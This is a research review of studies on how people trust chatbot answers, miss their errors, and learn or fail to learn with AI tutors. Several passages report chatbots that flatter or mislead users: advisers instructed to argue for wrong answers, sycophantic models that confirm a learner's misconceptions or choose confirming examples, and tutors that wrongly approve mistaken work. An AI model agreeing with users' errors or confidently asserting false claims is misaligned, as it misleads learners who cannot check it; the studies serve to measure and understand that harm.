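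Confident phrases in the argument, such as "without doubt", also lowered the odds that a reader would report an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording. Readers did not say they trusted the system more, so a poll that asked only about trust would have missed this effect. Readers who agreed with the model's verdict were also less likely to report a problem with its reasoning.

### Learning which assistant to trust

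Even if people cannot judge each answer, they might learn from experience that one assistant is better than another. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered those five again.

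In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, a reliable version always argued for the right answer and an unreliable version always argued for the wrong one. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. This tested whether people would be more willing to change their minds for an adviser with a good record. In the two experiments that used conversations throughout, participants also read a warning that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically.

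Some participants received *outcome feedback*, meaning that after each conversation they learned from a source other than the chatbot which answer was right. Others had to judge the chatbot from the conversations alone.

| Share who adopted the adviser's answer in the last conversation | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
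| Second experiment, without feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Third experiment, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Third experiment, without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on the adviser that had been wrong. Without it, they followed both advisers about equally, and the ten-point difference in the last row could be due to chance. The third experiment is the best test because the researchers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and the final question was one the participant had answered correctly and felt very sure about. Participants who had received four wrong answers and no feedback still followed the adviser and gave up their correct answer almost half the time.

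People noticed some signs that the adviser was unreliable. In a survey at the end of the second experiment, people who had received no feedback rated the unreliable adviser as wrong more often than the reliable one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), although they had followed both about equally. In the first experiment, 61% of the people with the unreliable adviser adopted its final answer, but the group afterwards rated its reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7. The final question in both experiments was one they had felt unsure about, which probably made them more likely to follow the adviser.

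A fourth experiment, with American adults recruited online, compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. In the first conversation, before anyone could judge the adviser's record, the model persuaded 83% of the people who had disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. By the last conversation, the figure was 90% for a model that had always been right and 55% for one that had been right half the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these systems and lose it when they learn of mistakes, rather than building it up through good experiences.

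Knowledge gave people some protection against false answers if they felt sure of it. Combining the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that a person who was 90% confident was about 17 percentage points easier to persuade of a true answer than of a false one. At 50% confidence, the difference almost disappeared. This is a problem for chatbot users, who tend to ask about things they are unsure of. The researchers had picked difficult questions, and even among answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong.

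Participants who enjoy thinking hard about problems were harder to persuade, as Shaw and Nave also found, but those who described themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were not.

### Weaker and stronger models

The reliable and unreliable advisers resemble a strong and a weak model, but the difference between them was extreme. Free and paid versions of a chatbot both get most ordinary questions right, so a user has far less evidence of which is more reliable.

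Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one model is right 95% of the time and another 80%, and a user learns the true answer to ten questions. The chance of finding no mistakes is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, with the stronger model and 0.80¹⁰, or about 11%, with the weaker one, so ten checked answers are a useful but unreliable guide to a model's accuracy. After twenty, the user should expect about one mistake from the stronger model and four from the weaker one. But someone who learns the truth about only one answer in ten would need to ask 200 questions to have twenty checked answers.

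Smaller gaps are practically impossible to notice when using ChatGPT for homework. If Luna's responses contain an error 11.4% of the time and Sol's 9.6%, the middle case in the earlier comparison, a user would need to check several thousand answers from each to tell them apart reliably.

A search found no experiment that randomly assigned people to a weaker or a stronger commercial model, hid which one they had, and compared how much people trusted each. Jones and colleagues used only one model in each experiment and say they cannot compare people's responses to different models.

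The closest equivalent, *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), compared accuracy rather than trust. In its main part, 650 people recruited online answered questions about mathematics, physics and moral situations with help from an unnamed "AI Chatbot". The chatbot was randomly either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. Participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer.

When the models answered the questions by themselves, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate on average. The difference was 9 points among people who could use the chatbot straight away, and 5 among those who first had to try the question alone. If everyone had pasted in the question and copied the reply, the difference should have stayed at about 25 points.

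This is the most encouraging evidence that ordinary users can compensate for a weak model, but spotting errors explains only part of why the gap between the models narrowed. Chang and colleagues found that users sometimes recognised mistakes in the reasoning, and Llama made more of them. The gap also narrowed because people using GPT-4o often did worse than the model did alone. They introduced ambiguity when they put the question in their own words, whereas the standard test gives a model the full question and all the possible answers.

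The questions also suited users who wanted to check the answers, because a person can follow the steps of a school algebra problem and find the mistake. Small models are weakest on obscure facts, and an answer about one may have no steps to check.

### How far the experiments apply to ordinary use

The chatbots in these experiments were wrong more often than commercial chatbots were in most of the recent tests of election and news questions. Shaw and Nave's was wrong about half the time, and the one in the film experiments was nearly always wrong. The experiments therefore exaggerate the total harm, but not necessarily how often people accept a given wrong answer. They may even understate how often this happens if the accuracy paradox that Li, Yi and Chen describe is real. Marcoccia and colleagues cite older research on automated systems that supports this possibility.

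Another objection applies mainly to Jones and colleagues, whose model was instructed to persuade people of falsehoods. An ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake has no such instructions and may back down when a user objects. The persuasion clearly mattered. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a short message that named an answer without arguing for it, and 17% adopted that answer in the final round, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Even so, the short messages produced a similar pattern. With feedback, 25% followed a reliable source and 6% an unreliable one, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback.

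The film experiments avoid this problem because the wrong answers were mistakes the model made without being told to deceive anyone. People still accepted them, so a chatbot can mislead someone who has no answer of their own even without arguing well.

The stakes in all these studies were small, at most a few dimes and a lottery ticket. Bonuses made people more careful, so someone asking about the dose of a medicine may well check the reply more carefully than a participant in a puzzle experiment, though how much more is unknown. But many everyday questions also have low stakes, and people get no bonus for getting them right.

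The evidence that people cannot tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one without feedback comes only from psychology undergraduates at one American university, whose average age was about 21. The fourth experiment had older participants, but all of them received feedback. By contrast, both laboratory participants and adults recruited online followed wrong advice.

Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up, and Shaw and Nave gave their online participants a similar instruction. Their results therefore show only how well people recognise mistakes using the chatbot and their own knowledge and reasoning. At home, people who feel unsure can check another source. But they may not feel unsure often enough to do so, since access to AI raised confidence in both the puzzle and the film experiments.

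Outside the laboratory, people sometimes challenge what chatbots tell them. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used an AI model to sort users' replies in nearly 100,000 English-language conversations from 2023 to 2025. Users responded to a checkable claim or recommendation in 368,644 replies, and in 28.7% of these they questioned or disputed it, for example by asking for a source or offering a correction.

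However, the records do not show whether the answers were right, so nobody can tell how many of these challenges caught a mistake and how many rejected something true. A user who asks "are you sure?" is also checking the claim with the same system that produced it. The figure misses anyone who checked on another website. It also leaves out answers the user never replied to, and many quick factual questions probably end that way. People who share their conversations publicly or volunteer them for research may not be typical users.

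Biswas and Lin also found that almost a third of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a visible web address. Saving the conversations may have removed some links. If an answer never had one, a user who wanted to verify the claim had to find the source without help.

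## What wrong explanations do to learners

A beginner who gets a wrong explanation from a chatbot usually accepts it and then makes mistakes on problems that depend on it. Among learners of introductory statistics, chatbot errors cut accuracy on practice problems by more than half. In one trial, however, learners improved even though all their feedback was wrong. Wrong explanations do less harm when learners notice the errors, but beginners are the least likely to notice them.

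### A mistake that a beginner cannot see

Suppose a student is learning regression, a method for estimating how one quantity varies with others. A textbook example predicts that households without children spend 900 euros a year on holidays, and gives a figure of −200 euros for a variable called "children in the household". The variable is either 1 for yes or 0 for no, so the prediction for any household with children is 700 euros. The student asks a chatbot what the −200 means, and it replies that each additional child reduces holiday spending by 200 euros.

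The next problem is about a family with one child. The student subtracts 200 from 900 and gets 700, which is correct, so the explanation seems to work. The problem after that is about a family with three children. The student subtracts 600 and gets 300 euros, but the right answer is still 700. Because the explanation has already worked once, a student who is told only that 300 is wrong will probably recheck the multiplication, which was correct, instead of the explanation.

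*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined 2,389 comments that GPT-4 wrote on 70 University of Munich students' answers to a mock exam in introductory statistics. Although the software gave the model the lecturers' solutions, 167 of the comments (7%) contained an error. Errors were more common where students most needed an explanation. By the study's counts, about 11% of the comments on wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of the comments on right answers.

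Herklotz and colleagues distinguish mistakes that students should notice from plausible ones that mislead them without warning. Ten students correctly answered that people spend 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income, and the model corrected this to 30 cents. Most students would see that this correction was absurd, though it might worry someone who had been unsure. The misread variable is much harder to spot, as is the model's mistake of treating ordered data, such as ratings from poor to excellent, as unordered categories. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of respondents called the feedback useful, so satisfaction is a poor sign that explanations are right.

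The 7% figure comes from an exam that students sat in January 2024, with a version of GPT-4 from the previous year, so it is not a current error rate. The researchers counted as an error anything that might confuse a first-term student, including mistranslated words.

To reject the explanation about children, the student would have to know how to read a two-valued variable, which is what the student was asking about. In *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, a review of research on teaching software engineering, Mahmoud (2026) points out that fluent answers can be most persuasive to the learners who know least. In one study of beginning programmers from the review, stronger students could ignore an AI's poor suggestions, while the same suggestions led struggling students further off course.

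A second source is also less help for checking an explanation than for checking a fact. A learner can compare two dates without knowing any history, but has to understand a second explanation well enough to see that it disagrees with the first. A textbook might say that the coefficient "gives the difference associated with the variable", and a beginner could think this agrees with the chatbot.

### Planted errors in a statistics course

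In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) gave learners plenty to check the chatbot against, whereas people in the main experiments on reliance often had nothing. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics and put it in an online course much like those on commercial learning sites. For some learners, the chatbot made a specific factual error about the topic they were studying.

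The 177 participants, who included college students and older adults, worked through practice problems and used the chatbot as they liked. They could also use an online textbook and search the web. Every reply had a button below it for reporting a problem, and participants could earn a small bonus for using it, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), from the institute where Tiffany Li teaches.

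On average, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those whose chatbot made errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, while those whose chatbot made none got 60 to 66% of the same problems right. Some people may have noticed a mistake without reporting it, but the size of the drop suggests that most mistakes went unnoticed. Undetected errors also lowered learners' belief in their own ability, and students who blame themselves for failing have even less reason to suspect the explanation.

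Many participants checked a reply only if they saw a conflict with what they already knew. This is a sensible rule for experts, who will usually notice when something is wrong, but a beginner may notice no conflict or may hold a mistaken belief that the wrong reply confirms. Other participants, especially those new to a topic, assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did and accepted its answers. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors correctly more often.

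The errors affected some learners more than others. People with less experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report a mistake. Practice scores fell furthest among women and among those who knew least about statistics beforehand. Li suggests finding out why each group struggles before designing help for it. In the meantime, she advises teachers to consider keeping chatbots away from students who are new to a concept and introducing the tools later for revision. This advice is hard to follow for people who learn alone, because they most want an explanation when a concept is new to them.

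These results have limits. Li and colleagues describe the design as quasi-experimental, which generally means weaker control over who ends up in which group than in a fully randomised trial, although they used statistical methods to estimate cause and effect. The practice scores come from the learning session itself, so they don't show whether anyone still held the wrong idea a month later. (The same team later tried a redesigned chatbot, in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026).)

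### Agreeing with a learner's own mistake

The wrong idea can also come from the learner. A student might write "I think each child lowers spending by 200 euros, is that right?", and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may well say yes.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested this on 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes to repair a faulty program with a chatbot's help, then did the same with a second program and a different chatbot. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, but the researchers had instructed one to support whatever the student believed.

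One of the programs predicted who earns a high income. It had four planted faults, including *overfitting*, which means it matched its training examples so closely that it did badly on new ones. A student might wrongly suspect the opposite fault and ask how to fix it. The agreeable chatbot would then tend to help with the unneeded repair, while the other would tend to point out the misunderstanding.

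The researchers scored each repaired program on a scale where 0% meant no better than the faulty original and 100% as good as a version with every fault fixed. Students improved their programs by an average of 49.3% with the corrective chatbot. With the agreeable one, the average was 4.8%, too small to distinguish from no improvement. Results varied greatly between students, and some programs ended up worse than the original.

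Before and after each session, the students also rated how sure they were of 12 statements about the program. The corrective chatbot weakened their false beliefs, while the agreeable one left them about as strong as before. The number of correct beliefs did not clearly differ, so the effect was mostly on how strongly students held their beliefs.

In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 24 students (71%) did not describe anything like the difference in agreement between the two chatbots. Twelve noticed no difference, and five noticed something else, such as the tone or formatting. They rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. Some blamed their own questions for the poorer results. One student who had followed useless advice for several turns said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

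Corrections don't always work either. Another student was certain that a program using only six pieces of information about each person could not be overfitting. When the corrective chatbot said that it was, the student ignored it, didn't fix the problem, and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed.

The experiment probably exaggerates the difference between real chatbots. A separate model, which had access to the solutions, identified the student's wrong beliefs for both chatbots. An ordinary chatbot would have to identify them itself and would sometimes fail, so it would correct students less effectively than the better of these two. The sample was also small and came from a single university. Agreement did less harm to students who used chatbots often, which fits Li's finding that experienced users reported more errors.

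*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports a larger experiment that included a chatbot with no instruction to agree. The experiment asked 557 adults to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and said how sure they were. GPT-5.1 then showed them another set, they guessed again, and after a third round they gave their final answer.

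| How GPT-5.1 chose the next set of numbers | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Its own choice, with instructions to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Its own choice, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

People did about as badly with ordinary GPT-5.1 as with the version told to confirm their guesses, and both versions made them more confident. The chatbot could mislead people without saying anything false. If someone guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and the chatbot offers 8-10-12, that example also fits the true rule, but the problem is that the chatbot picked it because it fits the guess.

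Batista and Griffiths show with probability theory that this can mislead even a perfectly rational learner. By Bayes' rule, a learner's confidence in a hypothesis *h* after seeing an example *d* is proportional to

*p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*)

where *p*(*h*) is the earlier confidence and *p*(*d* | *h*) is the chance of seeing that example if *h* is true. Suppose a learner gives equal weight to "all even" and "even, going up by two", and considers only the numbers from 1 to 100. There are 125,000 sets that fit the first rule and only 48 that fit the second. If each rule produced its sets at random, 8-10-12 would be about 2,600 times as likely under the narrow rule, so the learner should become almost certain of it. This reasoning is sound if the example was random, but it wasn't. A random example such as 40-6-82 would have ruled out the narrow guess immediately.

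Students do something similar when they ask a chatbot for "another example" of an idea they have slightly wrong. They may get a correct example that also fits their mistaken version, just as the family with one child fitted both readings of the −200. However, the study used a number puzzle designed so that the natural guess is too narrow, and other misconceptions may be easier to expose. The comparison between ordinary GPT-5.1 and random numbers was also exploratory, not one of the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance.

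Smaller models seem more likely to go along with a student's mistake. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a student's remark such as "Is it" followed by one of the options. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest, got 68% right without a remark. Its accuracy rose to about 83% when the student mentioned the right answer and fell to about 53% when the student mentioned a wrong one. The gap between a right and a wrong suggestion was therefore roughly 30 points, compared with about 8 for GPT-4o. This means the small model gives much less reliable help to students who don't already have a good idea of the answer, even though they need it more.

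Newer models were not always better at this, since GPT-4.1 gave in to students slightly more than the older GPT-4o did. All five models are now old, and they had to answer with a single letter, with no room to reason. Small models also start with less knowledge. *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues, 2026) found significant differences on university computer-science questions between smaller models and the best performers, GPT-4o and GPT-5.

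### When a mistake helps

Teachers sometimes put mistakes on the board on purpose, because finding them makes students think. A chatbot's mistakes could work the same way. The student in the holiday example might go on to predict that a family with five children spends −100 euros. Spending can't be negative, so the student would go back to the table, see that the variable can only be 0 or 1, and probably never misread such a variable again.

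The best support for this idea is a randomised trial, also from 2025. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners twelve mathematics problems on an online tutoring platform. One group got AI-written feedback that was entirely correct. A second group got feedback that contained errors half of the time, and a third got feedback that always contained errors. A fourth group got no feedback. Everyone answered the same questions before and after the lessons.

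Learners improved significantly whether their feedback was always correct or always wrong, and both groups gained more than learners without feedback. The group with wrong feedback spent longer on the problems and felt more confused. Steinbach and colleagues think these learners noticed the errors and learned by working out what was wrong.

This result is hard to apply to ordinary chatbots, because the group whose feedback was right half the time did not improve significantly. When all the feedback is wrong, a learner soon finds out not to trust any of it. When half of it is right, the learner has to judge each piece separately. A real chatbot puts learners in the same position, though it usually makes far fewer mistakes. The lack of a significant gain gives no support to the hope that occasional errors will teach people something, but it doesn't prove that mixed feedback was useless.

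The subject also matters, because mathematics problems are often easy to check, while a wrong explanation of a statistical concept may have no simple test. Li's learners were studying statistical concepts, and their scores fell. This could explain why two studies presented at the same conference suggest different conclusions, although they also differed in their learners, their errors and how they measured learning.

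Learners who knew more mathematics at the start of Steinbach's trial were better at recognising wrong feedback, but their prior knowledge did not measurably change how much they gained from it. The trial therefore does not support Li's finding that errors do more damage to the learning of those who know less.

Herklotz and colleagues also accept that a mistake can strengthen a student's understanding if the student confidently notices it. In practice, people often need outside help to notice. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of programming students, one student said that some code removed everything from a list *except* text, when it actually removed the text. The AI tutor accepted this description. The student realised the mistake only after seeing model answers, and attributed it to the AI's poor memory. A human tutor in the same study wrongly rejected a correct answer,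 but quickly noticed the error and retracted the judgement.

A beginner who notices that something is wrong may still not know where the fault lies. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student whose chatbot repeatedly failed to correct some faulty code and then said the code had no fault. The student had to decide whether the chatbot or the exercise was mistaken. Another student got an error message they couldn't understand from a program the chatbot had just claimed to have fixed.

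Errors can also teach people about chatbots rather than about mathematics or programming. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children designed their own chatbots, and the researchers arranged for poorly designed ones to give fluent but false replies, without telling the children. The researchers reasoned that students have to see mistakes to learn about them. This takes place in a lesson, where an adult can explain afterwards what happened, but a child doing homework alone has no one to do that.

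### Mistakes in real classes

Experiments with planted errors don't measure how often students meet a wrong explanation, and results from older models can mislead. In research from 2024, ChatGPT's error rate in statistics was 29%, according to The Hechinger Report. A method called self-consistency reduced it to 13%, and the same method reduced the rate in algebra to 2%. Today's models are far better at mathematics, so these figures mainly show that reliability in one subject doesn't carry over to another.

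More recent evidence comes from chatbots that college teachers set up for their own courses by writing instructions in ordinary language. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EduWild*, analysed 900 conversations that students and other intended users had with 35 of these chatbots between February 2025 and July 2026. They found that 10.1% of the conversations contained incorrect content, which includes false statements, miscalculations and wrongly marked answers.

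The 10.1% figure is the share of conversations with an error, not of replies. Half of the conversations had seven messages or fewer, counting both sides, so the share of replies with an error must be well below 10%. But students come back, and if each conversation independently has a 10.1% chance of containing an error, a student who has 20 of them over a term has about an 88% chance of meeting at least one.

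The chatbots far more often failed to teach the way the teacher had asked. In 53.8% of conversations they skipped a step in the instructions, such as finding out what the student already knew or summing up at the end. They gave too much information at once in 27.1%, and in 8.6% they revealed the solution before the student had tried the problem. In more than half of the conversations where they revealed it early, they had not first asked what the student knew or had tried. A chatbot that never asks what a student thinks is less likely to discover a misconception, even if it says nothing false.

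When the researchers exported the data, most of the 35 chatbots ran on Claude, nearly always Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the rest on GPT models. Some earlier conversations must have used older models. Five chatbots accounted for more than half of the conversations, so the averages depend heavily on a few courses. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the labelling. Its labels agreed well with those of two researchers on a sample of 45 conversations, but it might sometimes miss a mistake plausible enough to fool a student.

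Better instructions can prevent some of the errors. Liu and colleagues wrote extra prompts for ten of the chatbots, telling them among other things to check their reasoning and not to claim more than the evidence supports. In a trial with 200 college students, the share of conversations with incorrect content fell from 10.3% to 2.1%. The chatbots also became somewhat more likely to give the answer away early. The students were playing a role rather than doing their own coursework, and the trial did not measure what they learned.

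A tutor built for teaching can do much better than this under close supervision. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a test in British classrooms of LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini adapted for education, with human experts overseeing its messages. The researchers found five factual errors in 3,617 messages, or about 0.1%. The students were working on set questions, and the tutor stepped in when they answered one wrong. Someone who asks a general chatbot about any topic shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

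A tutor can also leave a learner's mistake in place while saying very little that is false. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children built programs in Scratch, a language made of coloured blocks, while Gemini watched the screen and talked to them. The researchers classified 1,170 of its responses in classrooms. In 555 of them, the child's work contained a mistake that the tutor should have recognised, and Gemini missed 371 of these, about two thirds. In a smaller pilot it had missed only 8 out of 45. It once told a child that the blocks were now nested correctly when they were not. A child can at least run the program and see it go wrong, whereas a student working with a misread coefficient may not discover the mistake until the exam.

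## Whether correct explanations lead to learning

Students usually get more problems right while they have a chatbot, but without it they often know no more than students who worked without one, even when its answers were correct. Results tend to be better when a chatbot explains material or guides students' practice than when it does the work for them. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but there is little evidence that this alone would help students learn more.

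### Doing better and knowing more

Suppose two pupils get the same 20 algebra problems for homework. One works alone and solves 10, while the other uses a chatbot and solves 16. The second pupil's homework is better, but the scores don't show how much either pupil learned. To find out, a teacher would have to test both later without the chatbot, and the pupil who solved 10 might well do better.

Few studies make this comparison well. Researchers at Stanford University have twice searched for studies that can show what AI *caused*. Most such studies randomly assign students to work with or without AI. In March, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reported that only 20 of 818 papers met the researchers' standard. Fourteen of the 20 concerned students, and none of those 14 took place in an American school. AI improved students' work while they had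 access to it, but the results were mixed when they later worked without it.

In a November update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues raised the total to 52 out of 1,686 papers, 42 of them about students. They distinguish between using AI to produce work, such as an essay draft or homework answers, and using it for learning support, such as explanations, practice and feedback. Learning support has had better results, but neither use consistently improves learning.

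One trial in the update shows the risk of letting a chatbot produce the work. Brazilian business students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT took an average of 3.2 hours, while those using traditional sources took 5.8. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored lower. They may have learned less because they spent less time on the subject.

Rismanchian and colleagues found signs of the same problem in records from ALEKS, a website for practising mathematics. Students could easily paste text problems into a chatbot, but problems built around graphs were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on text problems when unsupervised. In supervised tests, their odds of getting text problems right fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. If they had got 70% right before, that would be a fall to about 64%. The records don't show who used a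 chatbot, but any other explanation would have to account for why results on text and graph problems diverged.

In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay about it, using either AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more immediately afterwards and a week later. The benefit persisted more among students who mainly asked the AI for explanations than among those who mainly had it draft their essays. However, students chose how to use the AI, so these two kinds of user may have differed in other ways.

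In other trials, students liked the AI tool but did not clearly learn more from it. Fifty German student teachers enjoyed analysing physics data with a chatbot more than with a spreadsheet, but their learning gains did not clearly differ. A trial this small could easily miss a moderate benefit.

Most of the new studies took place in higher education, many of them in science or computing, and only five were in American schools. Some found gains that lasted up to a week, but none showed gains lasting much longer. Walker and colleagues also found little evidence on which students benefit most or how access to better tools varies between schools. An AI model did the first screening of papers, so it may have discarded some good studies before anyone read them.

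### Practising with a chatbot in high school

The trial most often cited against chatbots took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand students there and reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which a scientific journal published in 2025. The students came from about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

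In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a mathematics topic and the students then practised it. Some classes practised with a plain chat version of GPT-4, some with a version that acted as a tutor, and some without AI. Afterwards, everyone took a test without AI.

| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice problems | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 48% better | 17% worse |
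| Tutoring version | 127% better | No clear difference |

These percentages are relative to the group without AI. If that group had averaged 60 marks on the test, students with plain chat would have averaged about 50.

Bastani and colleagues think students used the plain version as a crutch, because many just asked it for the answer. In surveys, students with the plain version didn't realize they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version overestimated how well they had done on the test.

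The comparison between the two versions doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of teaching method. GPT-4 solved about half of the problems correctly, according to The Hechinger Report. Its approach to the problem was wrong 42% of the time and its arithmetic 8% of the time. The tutoring version had the correct solutions and was also instructed to give hints instead of answers. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to test a plain chatbot with the correct solutions and a hint-giving tutor without them.

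Errors alone could have caused some of the 17% loss, since planted mistakes greatly reduced learners' scores in Li's statistics course. A current model would answer nearly all of these problems correctly, which would remove that harm but also make copying more rewarding. The 17% figure is therefore a poor predictor of how plain chat would affect students today.

The tutoring version better shows what correct help can achieve. Its safeguards prevented most of the harm, but students who had it scored about the same on the test as those without AI, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems.

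### Asking for solutions or for explanations

In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) largely removed the problem of accuracy, because the chatbot in their two laboratory experiments could solve every exercise. They taught the programming language Python to 176 students at a German university, most of whom had never used it. The students had 45 minutes to work through 24 short lessons, each with an exercise, and some had ChatGPT in a window beside the exercises. Everyone then took a 20-question test without ChatGPT.

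Having the chatbot made no significant difference to how much students improved. In the first experiment, those with ChatGPT solved 5.4 more questions on the final test than on a similar one beforehand, and those without it solved 4.8 more. In the second, the gains were 5.0 with ChatGPT and 4.2 without it.

In the first experiment, the laboratory's computers accidentally blocked copying and pasting. Lehmann and colleagues allowed it in the second, and students sent the chatbot an average of 7.7 messages instead of 4.5. They asked for more solutions but not more explanations, and they made 42% of their requests for a solution before attempting the exercise.

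Students who could paste finished about 1.73 more exercises. Each finished exercise went with about 0.67 more correct answers on the test, so this should have helped them. But for any given number of finished exercises, they got 1.41 fewer test questions right. The two effects nearly cancel out:

1.73 × 0.67 − 1.41 ≈ −0.25

The remaining loss of a quarter of a question is too small to distinguish from zero. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that students covered more topics but understood each one less. Put another way, the chatbot had done some of the extra exercises for them, which would teach them little.

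Requests for explanations had the opposite pattern. Among students who finished the same number of exercises, each request was associated with a test score about a quarter of a question higher. But students who asked for more explanations did not score higher overall, possibly because reading them left less time for exercises. Students also chose what to ask, so the explanations may not have caused the better understanding.

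Prior knowledge mattered more. Among students who scored above the median on the first test, those with the chatbot solved about 2.6 more questions at the end than those without it. The other students gained almost nothing overall from the chatbot, and they understood less of what they had covered. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the concern that beginners get the least from a chatbot. According to a Microsoft review of the evidence, Bastani and colleagues also found the greatest harm among the weakest students.

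Lehmann and colleagues also followed 113 students in two programming courses at a Dutch university in 2023. They measured how closely each answer resembled code that ChatGPT produced for the same question. The more a student's earlier answers had resembled ChatGPT's, the worse the student did on later questions. This could be because weaker students copy more, so the researchers also used ChatGPT's outages, which cut off access regardless of ability, to estimate the effect of copying itself. In that analysis, each copied answer lowered later grades by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

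That estimate is probably too large to take literally, though its direction is more believable. It implies a drop of 0.6 for a student who copied ten answers, in courses where the average was 0.95. The study also covered only copying, because the submitted code could not show who had asked for an explanation.

Students in the laboratory overestimated what the chatbot had taught them. On a five-point scale, those with access to it rated their progress about a third of a point higher than students without access who had learned just as much.

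### Reading a summary instead of searching

When someone looks up a topic out of curiosity, a chatbot saves them the work of finding and combining sources. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) tested whether this affects learning. They ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants, who learned about a topic from either a chatbot's summary or ordinary web links.

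*Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, from Science News Explores, reports that people who used a chatbot came away with shallower knowledge, even in experiments where the comparison group got identical facts and in one where the chatbot's answer included web links. They also wrote less informative advice on the topic and felt less invested in it. Melumad and Yun attribute this to summaries leaving people little to discover or put together themselves. This would also explain why adding links made no difference, if people read the summary and felt no need to open the links.

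These results come from participants' own reports and from human and software ratings of their writing, not from a test of what they knew. Someone may write a less detailed paragraph because the topic interested them less, rather than because they learned fewer facts.

These results are compatible with those of Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that people learned about as much about political issues from a chatbot as from a search engine. Chatbot users may learn the facts but do less with them, which matters most to a student who has to build an argument.

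### Explaining a mistake or helping the learner fix it

A chatbot could make up for some of this by explaining exactly what a learner got wrong. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) registered their predictions in advance, then tested that idea on 400 American adults who had failed to write a simple equation about a fence. They gave the participants three related problems to practise on.

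In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides *x* and *y*. A 10-foot gate in one side needs no fencing, so the correct equation is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500. After each attempt, participants got one of four kinds of feedback:

- the correct equation alone
- the correct equation with a general explanation and a diagram
- the same material plus, after a mistake, a few sentences about that particular mistake from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash
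- a conversation in which the same model asked questions to guide them to the answer, known as *Socratic tutoring*

One participant first wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and then whether the gate took up the whole side or only part of it. The participant saw the mistake and wrote the correct equation. Participants corrected 64% of their errors in this way. If they had not found the answer after six replies, the tutor gave it to them.

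On harder versions of the practice problems, people who had the Socratic tutor scored 9 percentage points higher than those who read explanations. Personalised explanations worked no better than general ones, and neither was reliably better than seeing the correct equation alone. People who got explanations still rated their feedback as more helpful. A clear, correct explanation of a learner's mistake can therefore feel useful without adding much to what they learn from trying a problem and seeing the answer.

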